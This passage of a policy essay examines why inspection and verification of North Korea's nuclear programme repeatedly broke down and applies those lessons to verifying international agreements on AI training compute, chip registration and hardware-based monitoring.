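The Americans had also given ground on access. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., NK Agree on Draft Verification Plan* contrasts October's terms, access by "mutual consent", with July's, access "upon request". DeSutter argued that the difference was small in practice, because inspectors always depend on the host country for transport, escorts and entry. Inspectors do depend on the host, but under a rule of mutual consent North Korea could refuse access to an undeclared site without violating the agreement.

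### What samples could show

Analysts could use the reactor's logs to estimate how much plutonium it should have made, then compare that estimate with the declaration. But North Korea wrote the logs, so it could have left out a campaign or altered them to match a false total.

Samples would have provided evidence that North Korea could not simply rewrite. Laboratories could have dated the plutonium in residues and waste, as they did in 1992, and checked whether the records listed every reprocessing campaign. DeSutter said that samples would help show what material was at a site and what had been there before, and that they had to leave the country because the analysis was too technical to do on site. Samples alone would not have settled everything, but Hecker expected "a high degree of confidence" about the amount of plutonium from sampling combined with access to documents and scientists.

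Samples can also raise unexpected questions. In late 2007 North Korea gave American officials samples of imported aluminium tubes to show that it had not used the tubes for enrichment. American technicians found traces of enriched uranium on the samples. This did not prove that North Korea was enriching uranium, since the tubes could have picked up the traces elsewhere, and the United States later accepted that North Korea had imported the tubes for conventional weapons. Still, samples that North Korea had chosen itself had added to the suspicion.

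Sampling was a bigger concession than the measures North Korea had accepted in writing, because North Korean officials could influence what inspectors saw and heard during a visit or an interview but would have no control over an American laboratory. North Korea had resisted sampling at the reprocessing plant since 1994, and in August 2008 its Foreign Ministry compared the American demands to the "special inspection" of the 1990s.

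Some officials saw the refusal mainly as bargaining. South Korea's foreign minister said that North Korea habitually created a crisis to win concessions. Gary Samore, a former White House official, predicted that North Korea would allow sampling "if the price is right". North Korea could have had both motives, because holding sampling back until the third phase would protect information about its nuclear past and leave it something valuable to bargain with.

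### The December deadlock

The six parties met in Beijing from 8 to 11 December. China tried to avoid the dispute over sampling with a draft that referred to "scientific verification procedures" and "international standards" but did not mention sampling. Hill said most delegations were prepared to work with the draft, but North Korea was not. According to the Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling*, Rice said afterwards that about 80 percent of the protocol was agreed, and that the rest concerned scientific procedures such as soil sampling.

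At that point, North Korea had completed 8 of the 11 disablement steps and received about 60 percent of the fuel or its equivalent. It had not completed another step in a year, although workers had unloaded about 3,000 more fuel rods, for a total of about 5,000.

North Korea slowed the unloading of rods in response to late fuel deliveries. It cut the rate from 80 rods a day at the start of 2008 to 30 in February and 15 in November. Unloading the remaining 3,000 or so rods would have taken 38 days at 80 a day, 100 days at 30 and 200 days at 15. The deliveries were late, as North Korea complained. It said in early July that only 40 percent of the fuel had arrived, and Hill told the Senate at the end of that month that 420,000 tons had been delivered. The United States had also slowed some of the disablement work for safety reasons.

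Either side could respond to a delay in this exchange by slowing its own deliveries or work, without breaking the agreement. Delisting, however, was a single act, and after October the United States could no longer offer it in return for sampling. By December the United States had also finished delivering its share of the fuel, so any further pressure had to come from the other four countries.

| Country | Aid delivered by the end of 2008 | Position after the December talks |
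|---|---|---|
| United States | 200,000 tons of oil, its full share | Stop all deliveries until North Korea accepts a verification protocol |
| Russia | 150,000 tons of oil | Deliver the remaining 50,000 tons |
| China | 50,000 tons of oil, plus some equivalent aid | Continue, with aid worth 99,000 tons due by the end of January |
| South Korea | 50,000 tons of oil, plus steel and other aid worth 124,000 tons | Reconsider a shipment of 3,000 tons of steel plates |
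| Japan | None | Give nothing until North Korea resolves the cases of Japanese citizens it abducted |

The State Department's spokesman claimed the parties had an "understanding" that fuel shipments would stop without progress on verification. Russia's envoy said Moscow was "surprised" to hear it, and China said the deliveries would continue. The official record, the *Chairman's Statement of the Six-Party Talks* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2008), supported Russia and China. In it, all six parties agreed to complete disablement and energy aid in parallel, with no mention of a verification condition.

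Japan's refusal to supply fuel had weakened the exchange from the start. The February 2007 agreement had put relations with Japan and energy aid in separate working groups, and stated that progress in one should not, in principle, affect progress in the others. But Japan never delivered any of its share, which was a fifth of the promised fuel. After the talks, Kim Gye Gwan warned that North Korea would "adjust the speed of disablement" if the aid stopped.

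### The expulsion of April 2009

The six parties did not meet again. On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket and said it had put a satellite into orbit. The UN Security Council condemned the launch on 13 April. The next day North Korea announced that it was leaving the talks for good and expelled the IAEA's inspectors and the American monitors. The inspectors removed their seals, switched off their cameras and left on 16 April. North Korea tested a second nuclear device on 25 May.

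Disablement delayed North Korea's production of new plutonium, and the reactor did not run again until 2013. But North Korea could still extract the plutonium already in the used fuel rods. Unloading the rods had counted as a disablement step because the reactor cannot run without fuel, yet it also put them in the storage pond, where North Korea could collect them for reprocessing. In November 2009 North Korea announced that it had reprocessed them.

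### The Leap Day deal and Hanoi

The next agreement failed within weeks over another unwritten term. On 29 February 2012 the United States and North Korea issued separate statements instead of signing a common text. Both described a pause in nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, with IAEA monitoring, and 240,000 tons of American food aid, but neither mentioned satellite launches.

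In March North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. American officials said they had warned its negotiators that any such launch would end the deal, since the rocket would use the same technology as a long-range missile. North Korea replied that a satellite launch was not a missile launch. The rocket failed on 13 April, the United States withdrew the food aid, and the inspectors never returned. The two governments' statements also differed on what would come next, since only North Korea's gave priority to sanctions relief and light-water reactors once the Six-Party Talks resumed.

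At Hanoi in February 2019, President Trump and Kim Jong Un could not agree on how much sanctions relief North Korea should receive for closing Yongbyon. Trump said afterwards that North Korea had wanted sanctions lifted "in their entirety". He also said the United States wanted more than Yongbyon and knew of other sites, including an enrichment plant. He did not name the plant, but outside analysts already suspected there was one at Kangson.

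North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, denied asking for full sanctions relief. He said North Korea had asked the UN to lift only parts of 5 of its 11 sanctions resolutions, the parts that hurt the civilian economy. In return, it would permanently dismantle all plutonium and uranium production at Yongbyon with American experts present. He called this the biggest step possible at the current level of trust and said the Americans had insisted on one more measure.

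The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The five resolutions dated from 2016 and 2017 and included bans on North Korean coal and textile exports and limits on the country's oil imports. Lifting their civilian provisions would have kept the sanctions on weapons but removed most of the economic pressure, leaving the United States with much less to offer in exchange for the weapons, the missiles and any enrichment plants outside Yongbyon.

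## Was verification the cause of the collapses?

Disputes over inspection set off the breakdowns of 1993 and 2008, and an accusation that nobody could check set off the one in 2002. But inspectors detected North Korea's false declaration in 1992 and reported within days that it had cut their seals in 2002, and detection did not prevent the collapse either time. The three rival explanations for the collapses are that North Korea only wanted to gain time, that the United States and its allies broke their own commitments, and that neither side could bind itself to keep its promises later.

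### Was North Korea only playing for time?

On this view, North Korea took the oil and food, benefited from the delays, and never meant to give up its weapons. Hecker and Serbin, in *Hinge Points*, call this the prevailing view in Washington and argue against it.

Uranium enrichment is the best evidence that North Korea never intended to disarm. It bought centrifuge equipment while inspectors watched its frozen reactor, and in 2010 it showed visitors a centrifuge hall. In October 2026 its foreign ministry said that sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The ministry's statement is good evidence of current policy, but weak evidence of what Kim Jong Un's father and grandfather intended in the 1990s.

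The explanation fits the plutonium freeze much less well. A government that only wanted time to build bombs had little reason to shut down its one working source of plutonium for eight years. According to the Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point*, North Korea in October 2002 had no nuclear weapons, less than a few kilograms of plutonium and only a fledgling centrifuge programme. It was also in the fourth year of a pause in missile launches it had declared unilaterally. American intelligence thought it might already have had one or two weapons, but by either account it had gained little during those eight years.

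Hecker and Serbin think that all three Kims followed a "dual-track strategy", pursuing diplomacy and weapons together and shifting effort between them as prospects changed. Hecker visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010, but at the invitation of hosts who wanted to convince Washington that their deterrent was real. He is therefore a better witness to what the plants could do than to what the leaders intended. The Arms Control Association's review of the book, *Hinge Points*, points out that he assumes cooperation was possible with the right incentives.

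Secret enrichment fits both accounts. The first predicts that North Korea would keep building at the same speed when talks went well, and the second that it would slow down. The freeze and the missile pause fit the second better. Records showing that the leadership had decided in 1994 to build weapons whatever Washington did would support the first. Evidence that North Korea had willingly given up something it could not easily rebuild would count against the first. The closest example is the two large reactors it left unfinished, but a poor country might have failed to complete them anyway. *Lessons of the Agreed Framework for Using Engagement as a Nonproliferation Tool* (Martin, 1999) describes an economy that had collapsed or was collapsing.

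### Did the United States and its allies change the terms?

Sigal argues in 38 North that whenever Washington went back on an agreement, North Korea did the same, and American security suffered. In 2002 John Bolton, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, saw the intelligence on North Korea's uranium enrichment as "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". James Kelly objected that the intelligence agencies still disagreed about when North Korea would have enough enriched uranium for a warhead. Bolton thought this was irrelevant because the programme was a violation either way.

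Sigal sides with Kelly. He calls an agreement verifiable if no militarily significant breach is likely to go undetected for long. By that standard, American intelligence had done its job, since it noticed the purchases years before anyone saw a working plant. Ending the deal allowed North Korea to reprocess the stored plutonium within months. Hecker and Serbin likewise blame Washington for not weighing the technical consequences of its decisions. By their count, North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2001 and about two decades later had nearly fifty. They also fault North Korea for sometimes speeding up its weapons work before giving diplomacy enough time.

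The reactors were late and the United States was slow to lift trade barriers, so President Bush was too generous when he said in March 2003 that it had "honored its side of the agreement" (quoted by the Nautilus Institute). In *The Domestic Politics of Implementation*, Aoki (2018) studied four episodes between 1995 and 2008 and interviewed 25 policymakers and experts. Aoki found that domestic politics, as well as North Korean conduct, led Washington to reduce its cooperation. William Perry, a former defence secretary, told Aoki that opposition in the Senate had made a normal relationship too politically damaging to pursue, and that he believed North Korea would have reciprocated. Aoki chose some of the episodes because domestic politics was likely to have had a strong effect in them. The study therefore shows that politics mattered, but not whether the deals would otherwise have worked.

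The Agreed Framework was in decline well before 2002. Martin wrote in 1999 that it had started to unravel by the end of 1998. The Clinton administration had tried to keep the nuclear deal separate from other disputes, but all the signatories increasingly linked them. North Korea contributed to the decline by test-firing a three-stage missile in August 1998 and sending submarines into South Korean waters. These acts weakened political support for the freeze, though neither broke it.

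American conduct cannot explain what happened in 1992 and 1993, when there was no nuclear deal with Washington to break. It also doesn't explain the centrifuges well, because North Korea was seeking them before Bush took office. The purchases were secret, so they look more like insurance than retaliation, which puts pressure on the other side only if the other side can see it. When North Korea wanted to protest late oil deliveries in 1998, it openly threatened to reopen its plants.

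The strongest evidence against this explanation would be a period when the other parties delivered everything on time and North Korea still broke its word. The autumn of 2008 comes closest. The United States took North Korea off the terrorism list and finished delivering its share of the oil, but North Korea still refused to commit to sampling in writing. This evidence is imperfect, because the delisting came two months after North Korea expected it and Japan had supplied no oil.

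### Promises that neither side could make binding

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war is costly for both sides and there should be some settlement that both prefer. One reason they may not reach it is a commitment problem, in which one side will later have an incentive to break the deal, both sides know this, and no higher authority can enforce the deal.

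Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would cost each state 100, and the winner would keep everything. With equal chances of winning, each expects 500 from the war minus 100 in costs, or 400. An even split gives each 500, so both prefer peace.

Now suppose that State A's chance of winning will rise to 80 percent next year. From then on, State B could expect a war to bring it only:

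0.2 × 900 − 100 = 80

State A could then offer State B as little as 80 in total over the remaining nine years. Even if A gave up the whole 100 this year, B would get only 180, so B does better by fighting now for an expected 400. A would promise to keep to the even split, but B has no reason to believe that promise.

The same problem arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both countries had wanted to avoid.

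North Korea's plutonium and reactors also gave it bargaining power. Without them, it would have had little means of making the United States keep its promises. Washington could reimpose sanctions far faster than North Korea could rebuild a reactor. The United States had a similar worry, because it could not take back power reactors once they were running.

This explains why the freezes held for a time while the deeper steps stalled. During the freeze of 1994 to 2002, North Korea could cut the seals and the United States could stop the oil, so each could respond quickly if the other cheated. Fearon notes that such problems disappear if the parties can trade concessions in small enough pieces, and the phased agreements tried to do this. But some concessions cannot be divided or taken back. For example, once a foreign laboratory has worked out how much plutonium a country made, the country cannot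 make that information secret again.

Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor whose motives never change, but elections can bring in governments with different aims. Clinton could not commit Bush to the Agreed Framework, and Sigal reports that new right-of-centre governments in Seoul and Tokyo demanded a written verification protocol in 2008. However, a new book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty about an adversary's domestic politics can make arms control possible, according to the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

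The commitment problem explains little about when deals collapse. Fearon concedes that the lack of an enforcer is constant in world politics, so it cannot by itself explain why one bargain fails and another holds. Better inspections also rescued a deal in 1999, which counts against this explanation. The visit to the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri removed a suspicion that had threatened American funding for the Agreed Framework. In 2002 a right to inspect might have shown how far the centrifuge programme had got, although American officials did not know where to look. Such a right would not have satisfied Bolton, who wanted the deal to end.

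### Why a state might refuse inspectors at military sites

A state may refuse inspections even if it is not cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections must be thorough enough that they would probably catch cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain by attacking. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible. They show mathematically that without this conflict, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

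How severe the dilemma is depends on what else inspectors would see. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to presidential palaces and to the office responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office because it also had the task of hiding the weapons programmes. But the United States was supporting plots against Saddam and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, which gave him good grounds to keep inspectors out. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

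North Korea has the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with a severe dilemma, though it is not one of their cases. Its government is secretive, its armed forces are involved in much of what inspectors would want to see, and it fears an American attack. Hecker and Serbin recount that in 2017 President Trump's advisers debated a limited strike on its nuclear and missile sites. An inspector's list of such sites would also serve as a target list. *New Approaches to Verifying and Monitoring North Korea's Nuclear Arsenal* (Panda, Dalton and colleagues, 2021) notes that North Korea has never declared the number or locations of its missile bases, which are heavily camouflaged and largely underground. On this reasoning, North Korea was bound to reject the American draft of July 2008, which asked for access to any site on request.

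The theory fits the 1993 dispute over the military building at Yongbyon less well. IAEA officials had already been inside the building's upper storey, and the agency had offered to protect any military secrets, but North Korea still refused an inspection. It may have feared the precedent more than the visit, since it had complained that inspecting one military site would lead to inspecting others.

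The theory also doesn't easily explain why North Korea refused to allow swipes in the reprocessing plant, a declared facility that inspectors were already entering. The secret there was the plutonium itself. The refusal fits better with Fearon's other explanation for failed bargains, that states know things about their own strength that others do not and have reasons to mislead them. North Korea would have lost leverage if swipes had pointed to only a few grams of undeclared plutonium, while signs of kilograms would have strengthened the case that it was hiding material for a bomb.

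North Korea has been more willing to accept checks that do not require letting anyone in. In 2018, during a pause in missile testing, it removed the upper parts of its largest stand for testing rocket engines so that satellites could confirm the stand was not in use. This supports Coe and Vaynman's argument, but North Korea's refusal to allow swipes counts against applying the argument to every dispute.

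One remedy they suggest is a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. The IAEA was meant to be roughly that, but North Korea accused it of passing results to Washington. The United States had infiltrated inspections in Iraq, which does not prove the accusation but makes the fear hard to dismiss.

### What followed the violations

After the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance in April 1993, the Security Council adopted resolution 825 on 11 May. It called on North Korea to comply and asked Hans Blix to continue consulting and report "in due time", but set no deadline and imposed no penalty. North Korea called the resolution a "grave encroachment" on its sovereignty and an obstacle to talks with the agency. Blix reported in September that there had been no progress on the two sites, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General*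 (1993).

North Korea could also leave the NPT under Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause. The state itself judges whether its supreme interests are at risk, and the clause does not exclude a state that is already in breach. North Korea had suspended its 1993 withdrawal with one day of the three-month notice period left, and in January 2003 it argued that it needed to wait only that one day. The safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains in the treaty, so by leaving, North Korea could claim that inspectors had no further rights, while keeping the plants and plutonium it had acquired as a member.

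The Council created its main sanctions regime in October 2006, after the first nuclear test, and tightened it repeatedly in 2016 and 2017. The sanctions did not stop the programme. In September 2017 North Korea tested a device with an estimated yield of 200 to 250 kilotons, which Hecker and Serbin consider consistent with a hydrogen bomb. But the sanctions did give other countries something to bargain with, as Kim's request for relief at Hanoi showed.

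A UN panel of experts investigated whether countries were enforcing the sanctions, and the Security Council renewed its mandate unanimously for 14 years. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. In the debate, reported in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2024), Russia argued that the panel had become biased and that open-ended sanctions had achieved nothing. It had wanted to tie the renewal to a one-year expiry date for the entire sanctions regime. The United States replied that the panel had begun reporting Russia's own violations. South Korea compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught, and said Russia wanted North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine.

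Russia's criticism of the sanctions' results had some merit, but it was a reason to change the sanctions, not to end reports on who was breaking them. CSIS's *Russia’s Veto* (2024) describes the veto as the third step in a Russian effort to undermine sanctions that Russia had once supported. The sanctions remain in force, but any permanent member of the Council can block a replacement for the panel.

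The United States announced that it would look for another way to monitor the sanctions (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). In October 2024, the United States and ten allies and partners set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), according to their joint statement (Mr. Sanctions, 2026, *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers*). Russia and China are not members, although the two longest chapters of the MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) are about them. The team relies on public sources and information from its members. Before publishing the report, it notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond.

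A group of like-minded governments can publish without risking a veto, but others can dismiss it more easily. North Korea calls one such group, the MSMT, a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). In June 2026, a human rights group in Seoul reported that North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded through a shipping network in China and Russia (AsiaOne, 2026, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*). The end of UN monitoring may have contributed, but the trade could also have grown because China and Russia had less interest in stopping it.

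### Failures of detection, access and response

| Episode | Detection | Access | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| False declaration, 1992–93 | Worked: samples contradicted it within months | Failed: North Korea refused two sites despite a legal duty to open them | Failed: the Council imposed no penalty |
| Enrichment, to 2002 | Partly worked: agencies saw purchases but could not find a plant | Missing: the freeze gave inspectors no right to search | Failed: stopping the oil led to the end of the plutonium freeze |
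| Restart of Yongbyon, 2002–03 | Worked: inspectors reported it within days | Failed: North Korea expelled them | Failed: nobody stopped the reprocessing |
| Plutonium declaration, 2008 | Incomplete: records without samples | Failed: no written agreement on sampling | Failed: the other parties disagreed about withholding aid |
| Centrifuge hall, 2009–10 | Failed, as far as is publicly known | Failed: no inspectors in the country | Failed: enrichment continued |

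The centrifuge hall was the only clear failure of detection, though detection also partly failed with the earlier enrichment programme. Inspectors lacked the access they needed every time, but for different reasons. In 2002 and 2008 the agreements did not include the necessary rights. Better drafting could have added them if North Korea had accepted it. In 1993 the IAEA already had strong evidence, a legal right of access and a formal finding of non-compliance. North Korea kept the sites closed anyway, and the following year it obtained an agreement that postponed the question of access.

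## What would an AI agreement have to verify?

In North Korea, inspectors mostly looked for undeclared plutonium or enriched uranium. An AI agreement could forbid several different things, and each kind of breach would leave different evidence. Researchers and AI developers have proposed caps on training runs, chip registration, required tests before release, and limits on using AI to do AI research.

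### Four kinds of rule

A cap forbids any training run above a set number of FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or ways to verify them. Four set a strict cap, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and three of those also set a lower level above which developers would need a licence or have to accept monitoring. Two would also limit computing speed. At the lower of the two speed limits, 10^19 FLOP a second, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, giving other states time to notice it. A state could break a cap by understating the size of a run, by presenting one large run as several small ones, or by training in secret.

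The European Union's AI Act already has such a threshold: it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and gives the developer extra duties. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that developers report their own compute figures and that regulators have no independent technical way to check them.

Under a registration rule, owners would declare their chips and report when they move, sell or scrap them. A breach would be a group of chips missing from the register, or registered chips that are not where they should be. This rule is simpler to verify than the others because it does not depend on what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that if an agreement only limits how much computing power each party owns, the verifier only has to look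 for undeclared chips.

A testing rule would require developers to check a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, before releasing it widely. A developer could skip the tests, hide a bad result, or submit a safer model than the one it releases. Verification can establish that the developer tested the right model, but not that the test was good enough to detect dangerous abilities. The 2026 *Summary* from MIRI, a research institute that wants an international agreement to halt or limit AI development, acknowledges that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

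Limits on AI-run research are the newest idea. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Willison (2026) reported that by early August 2026, 1,324 employees of such companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that companies and countries could slow down together only if they could verify that the others were also slowing down. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour a deal modelled on nuclear arms control.

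A breach of such a limit might consist of thousands of copies of a model designing and testing improvements to its successor. This would be hard to recognise from outside, because the copies would run in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers and each experiment could be far smaller than any cap on training. Inspectors would have to find out what the copies were working on, which is among the things an AI company most wants to keep secret.

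### What a state declares and what it leaves out

Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations, and divided correctness and completeness into two questions each for a verifier to answer. All four questions have counterparts in North Korea.

| Question for an AI agreement | Counterpart in North Korea |
|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Did the plutonium shown to inspectors in 1992 match the declared waste? |
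| Did the declared work comply with the rules? | Did the five frozen facilities stay shut after 1994? |
| Was there undeclared work on known chips? | Had the declared reprocessing plant run extra campaigns? |
| Are there undeclared chips elsewhere? | Was there a hidden enrichment plant? |

The verifier needs good answers to all four questions, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation under three of them but only 20 percent under the fourth, their chance of catching a well-informed cheat is about 20 percent. A state could also do half of a forbidden run on declared chips and half on hidden ones, so that neither part looks large enough to matter. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this by setting the threshold for each check at half the level in the agreement.

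### Six sources of evidence

The same paper describes six largely independent "layers" of verification, three that use hardware and three that rely on people. Each could in principle help answer all four questions, so one layer can catch what another misses.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could keep a cryptographically signed record of the chip's work, called an attestation. Confidential computing lets one party run an agreed test on another's secret data and see only the result. Chips on sale today have versions of both. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran tests without revealing their data to one another.

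These features were designed for commercial customers, and Harack doubts they would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break them. Baker and colleagues are equally wary, because individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading chip companies. A hardware flaw usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

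Network taps are separate devices that record data passing between chips or servers, so a verifier can compare the traffic with what the state declared without having to trust the chips. A link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps would have to sample the traffic or process it immediately. The most thorough versions would also require manufacturers to redesign hardware that sits next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, but a verifier would still have to work out whether the record matched the declaration.

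The third layer combines power meters and other sensors with spot checks. The verifier would rerun random pieces of the declared work on a trusted computer to see whether they gave the declared results. It would then check that the declared work accounted for the total work the chips had done. Estimating that total is difficult because a chip may use anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its capacity, and power use does not translate simply into FLOP.

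The resulting errors matter more when a state owns more chips. If a state has a million chips and the verifier cannot account for 5 percent of their work, the gap is equivalent to 50,000 chips running full time. At a typical speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second each, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The IAEA has the same difficulty at large plants, where a small percentage error in measuring plutonium can cover enough material for a bomb.

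The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three already exist and could be used soon. They rely on the many people involved in a major AI project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But nobody knows how well these methods would work against a government that picks loyal staff and watches them closely. A defector's account led analysts to Kangson, but they argued about the site for six years. Automation could also weaken these layers by leaving fewer people who know about a project.

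Baker and colleagues do not estimate how many years the technical layers would take to develop, but others do.

- Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect most methods to need years of research. They think engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device, for fitting to existing chips, in less than two years.
- Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become widespread. If work began now, that would mean waiting until some time between 2032 and 2034.
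- *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Harack, one of its authors, gave a similar estimate in April 2026.
- The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from two years to "total impossibility".

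The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. Testing one device takes much less time than fitting it to millions of chips, and a device that satisfies a cooperative company may not stop a hostile intelligence service. States would therefore have to rely mainly on people and physical inspections in the first years of an agreement. MIRI says inspectors could start counting chips in data centres almost immediately if governments let them in.

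### One training run in chips and megawatts

Consider a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

The site needs about 40 megawatts if each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would give 29 megawatts.

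The assumed chip speed matters more. Baker and colleagues use an H100's theoretical peak of 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, which it reaches only in favourable conditions such as low-precision arithmetic. They say that training commonly achieves about half of a chip's peak. At half that speed, fewer than 12,000 chips would be enough to break the rule, and they would draw about 16 megawatts. A verifier who assumed the slower speed could overlook a smaller site that could break the rule by running its chips faster.

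The table applies the original assumptions to the range of proposed caps.

| Size of run | Proposals with this strict cap | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 290,000 | 400 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres only above about 10 megawatts. Under the two higher limits, a forbidden run at a single site would be about as easy to spot as North Korea's reactors, but under the two lower limits it would be harder to spot, more like a centrifuge hall.

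A state could also use fewer chips for longer, completing the 10^26 run in 500 days with about 5,800. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state might also divide a large run among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Six such sites would have 30,000 chips in total, and each would draw only about 7 megawatts. Without the longer schedule, the run needs about one in 700 of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

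### How chips differ from plutonium

| | Plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Inspectors weigh and measure it, with some error; part of it ends up in waste and pipes | Separate items that inspectors can count and identify |
| Makers | A state can build its own reactor and reprocessing plant, as North Korea did | One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips |
| Visibility | Reactors and reprocessing plants are large and distinctive | Large data centres need conspicuous power and cooling equipment |
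| Evidence of past use | Isotopes in residues and waste show when and how operators made it | No radioactive trace; mainly records and staff |
| Civilian use | Few users, at specialised plants | Millions of chips in everyday commercial use |
| Ageing | Remains usable in weapons for decades | Newer chips overtake it within a few years |

Chip production is easier to monitor than plutonium production. Only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips require, and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could currently build a secret factory for advanced AI chips, because such a factory would be too large and complex.

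Large data centres are also much easier to spot than centrifuge plants. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10 megawatts of AI chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres and so draw 5,000 watts per square metre, roughly 30 times the figure for a centrifuge plant and half the figure for the old gaseous diffusion plants. The comparison holds only for large sites, because a hundred chips fit in a shipping container with cooling equipment like that of an ordinary commercial building.

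The biggest disadvantage for inspectors of AI is the lack of physical traces. In 1992 the IAEA could contradict North Korea's account of events two or three years earlier because its inspectors could tell from the plutonium when it had been separated. An AI chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has spent the year forecasting the weather. Inspectors who arrived after a training run would have to rely on employees, on finding the model, or on computer logs, which the state could alter or delete. They could still establish a baseline by counting the chips that exist when an agreement starts. But they could not work out everything those chips had done before, so monitoring would have to be in place before a run begins.

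Civilian use makes that monitoring more intrusive. Inspectors at Yongbyon checked a few plants with a narrow purpose, whereas inspectors in a commercial data centre could see customers' data, companies' unreleased models and perhaps government secrets. States would therefore have reasons to limit access even if they were keeping the agreement.

According to Ansari, the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, hidden chips that could match today's largest training run could manage only a sixteenth of the largest run two years later. A state that hid chips would fall behind unless it kept obtaining new ones, whereas plutonium hidden in 1990 would still be useful for weapons. But old chips can still do everything they could do when they were new, so inspectors would have to track them until they were destroyed.

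### What counting chips misses

The IAEA has been able to use its figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for one weapon for decades. A similar figure for chips would not last, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, the run that needed 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts would need only about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts after three years. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further.

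If the cap stayed at 10^26 FLOP, developers in the third year could legally train a model that would originally have required eight times as much computation. If negotiators lowered the cap, inspectors would have to find sites an eighth of the size. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden chips will become unworkable first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

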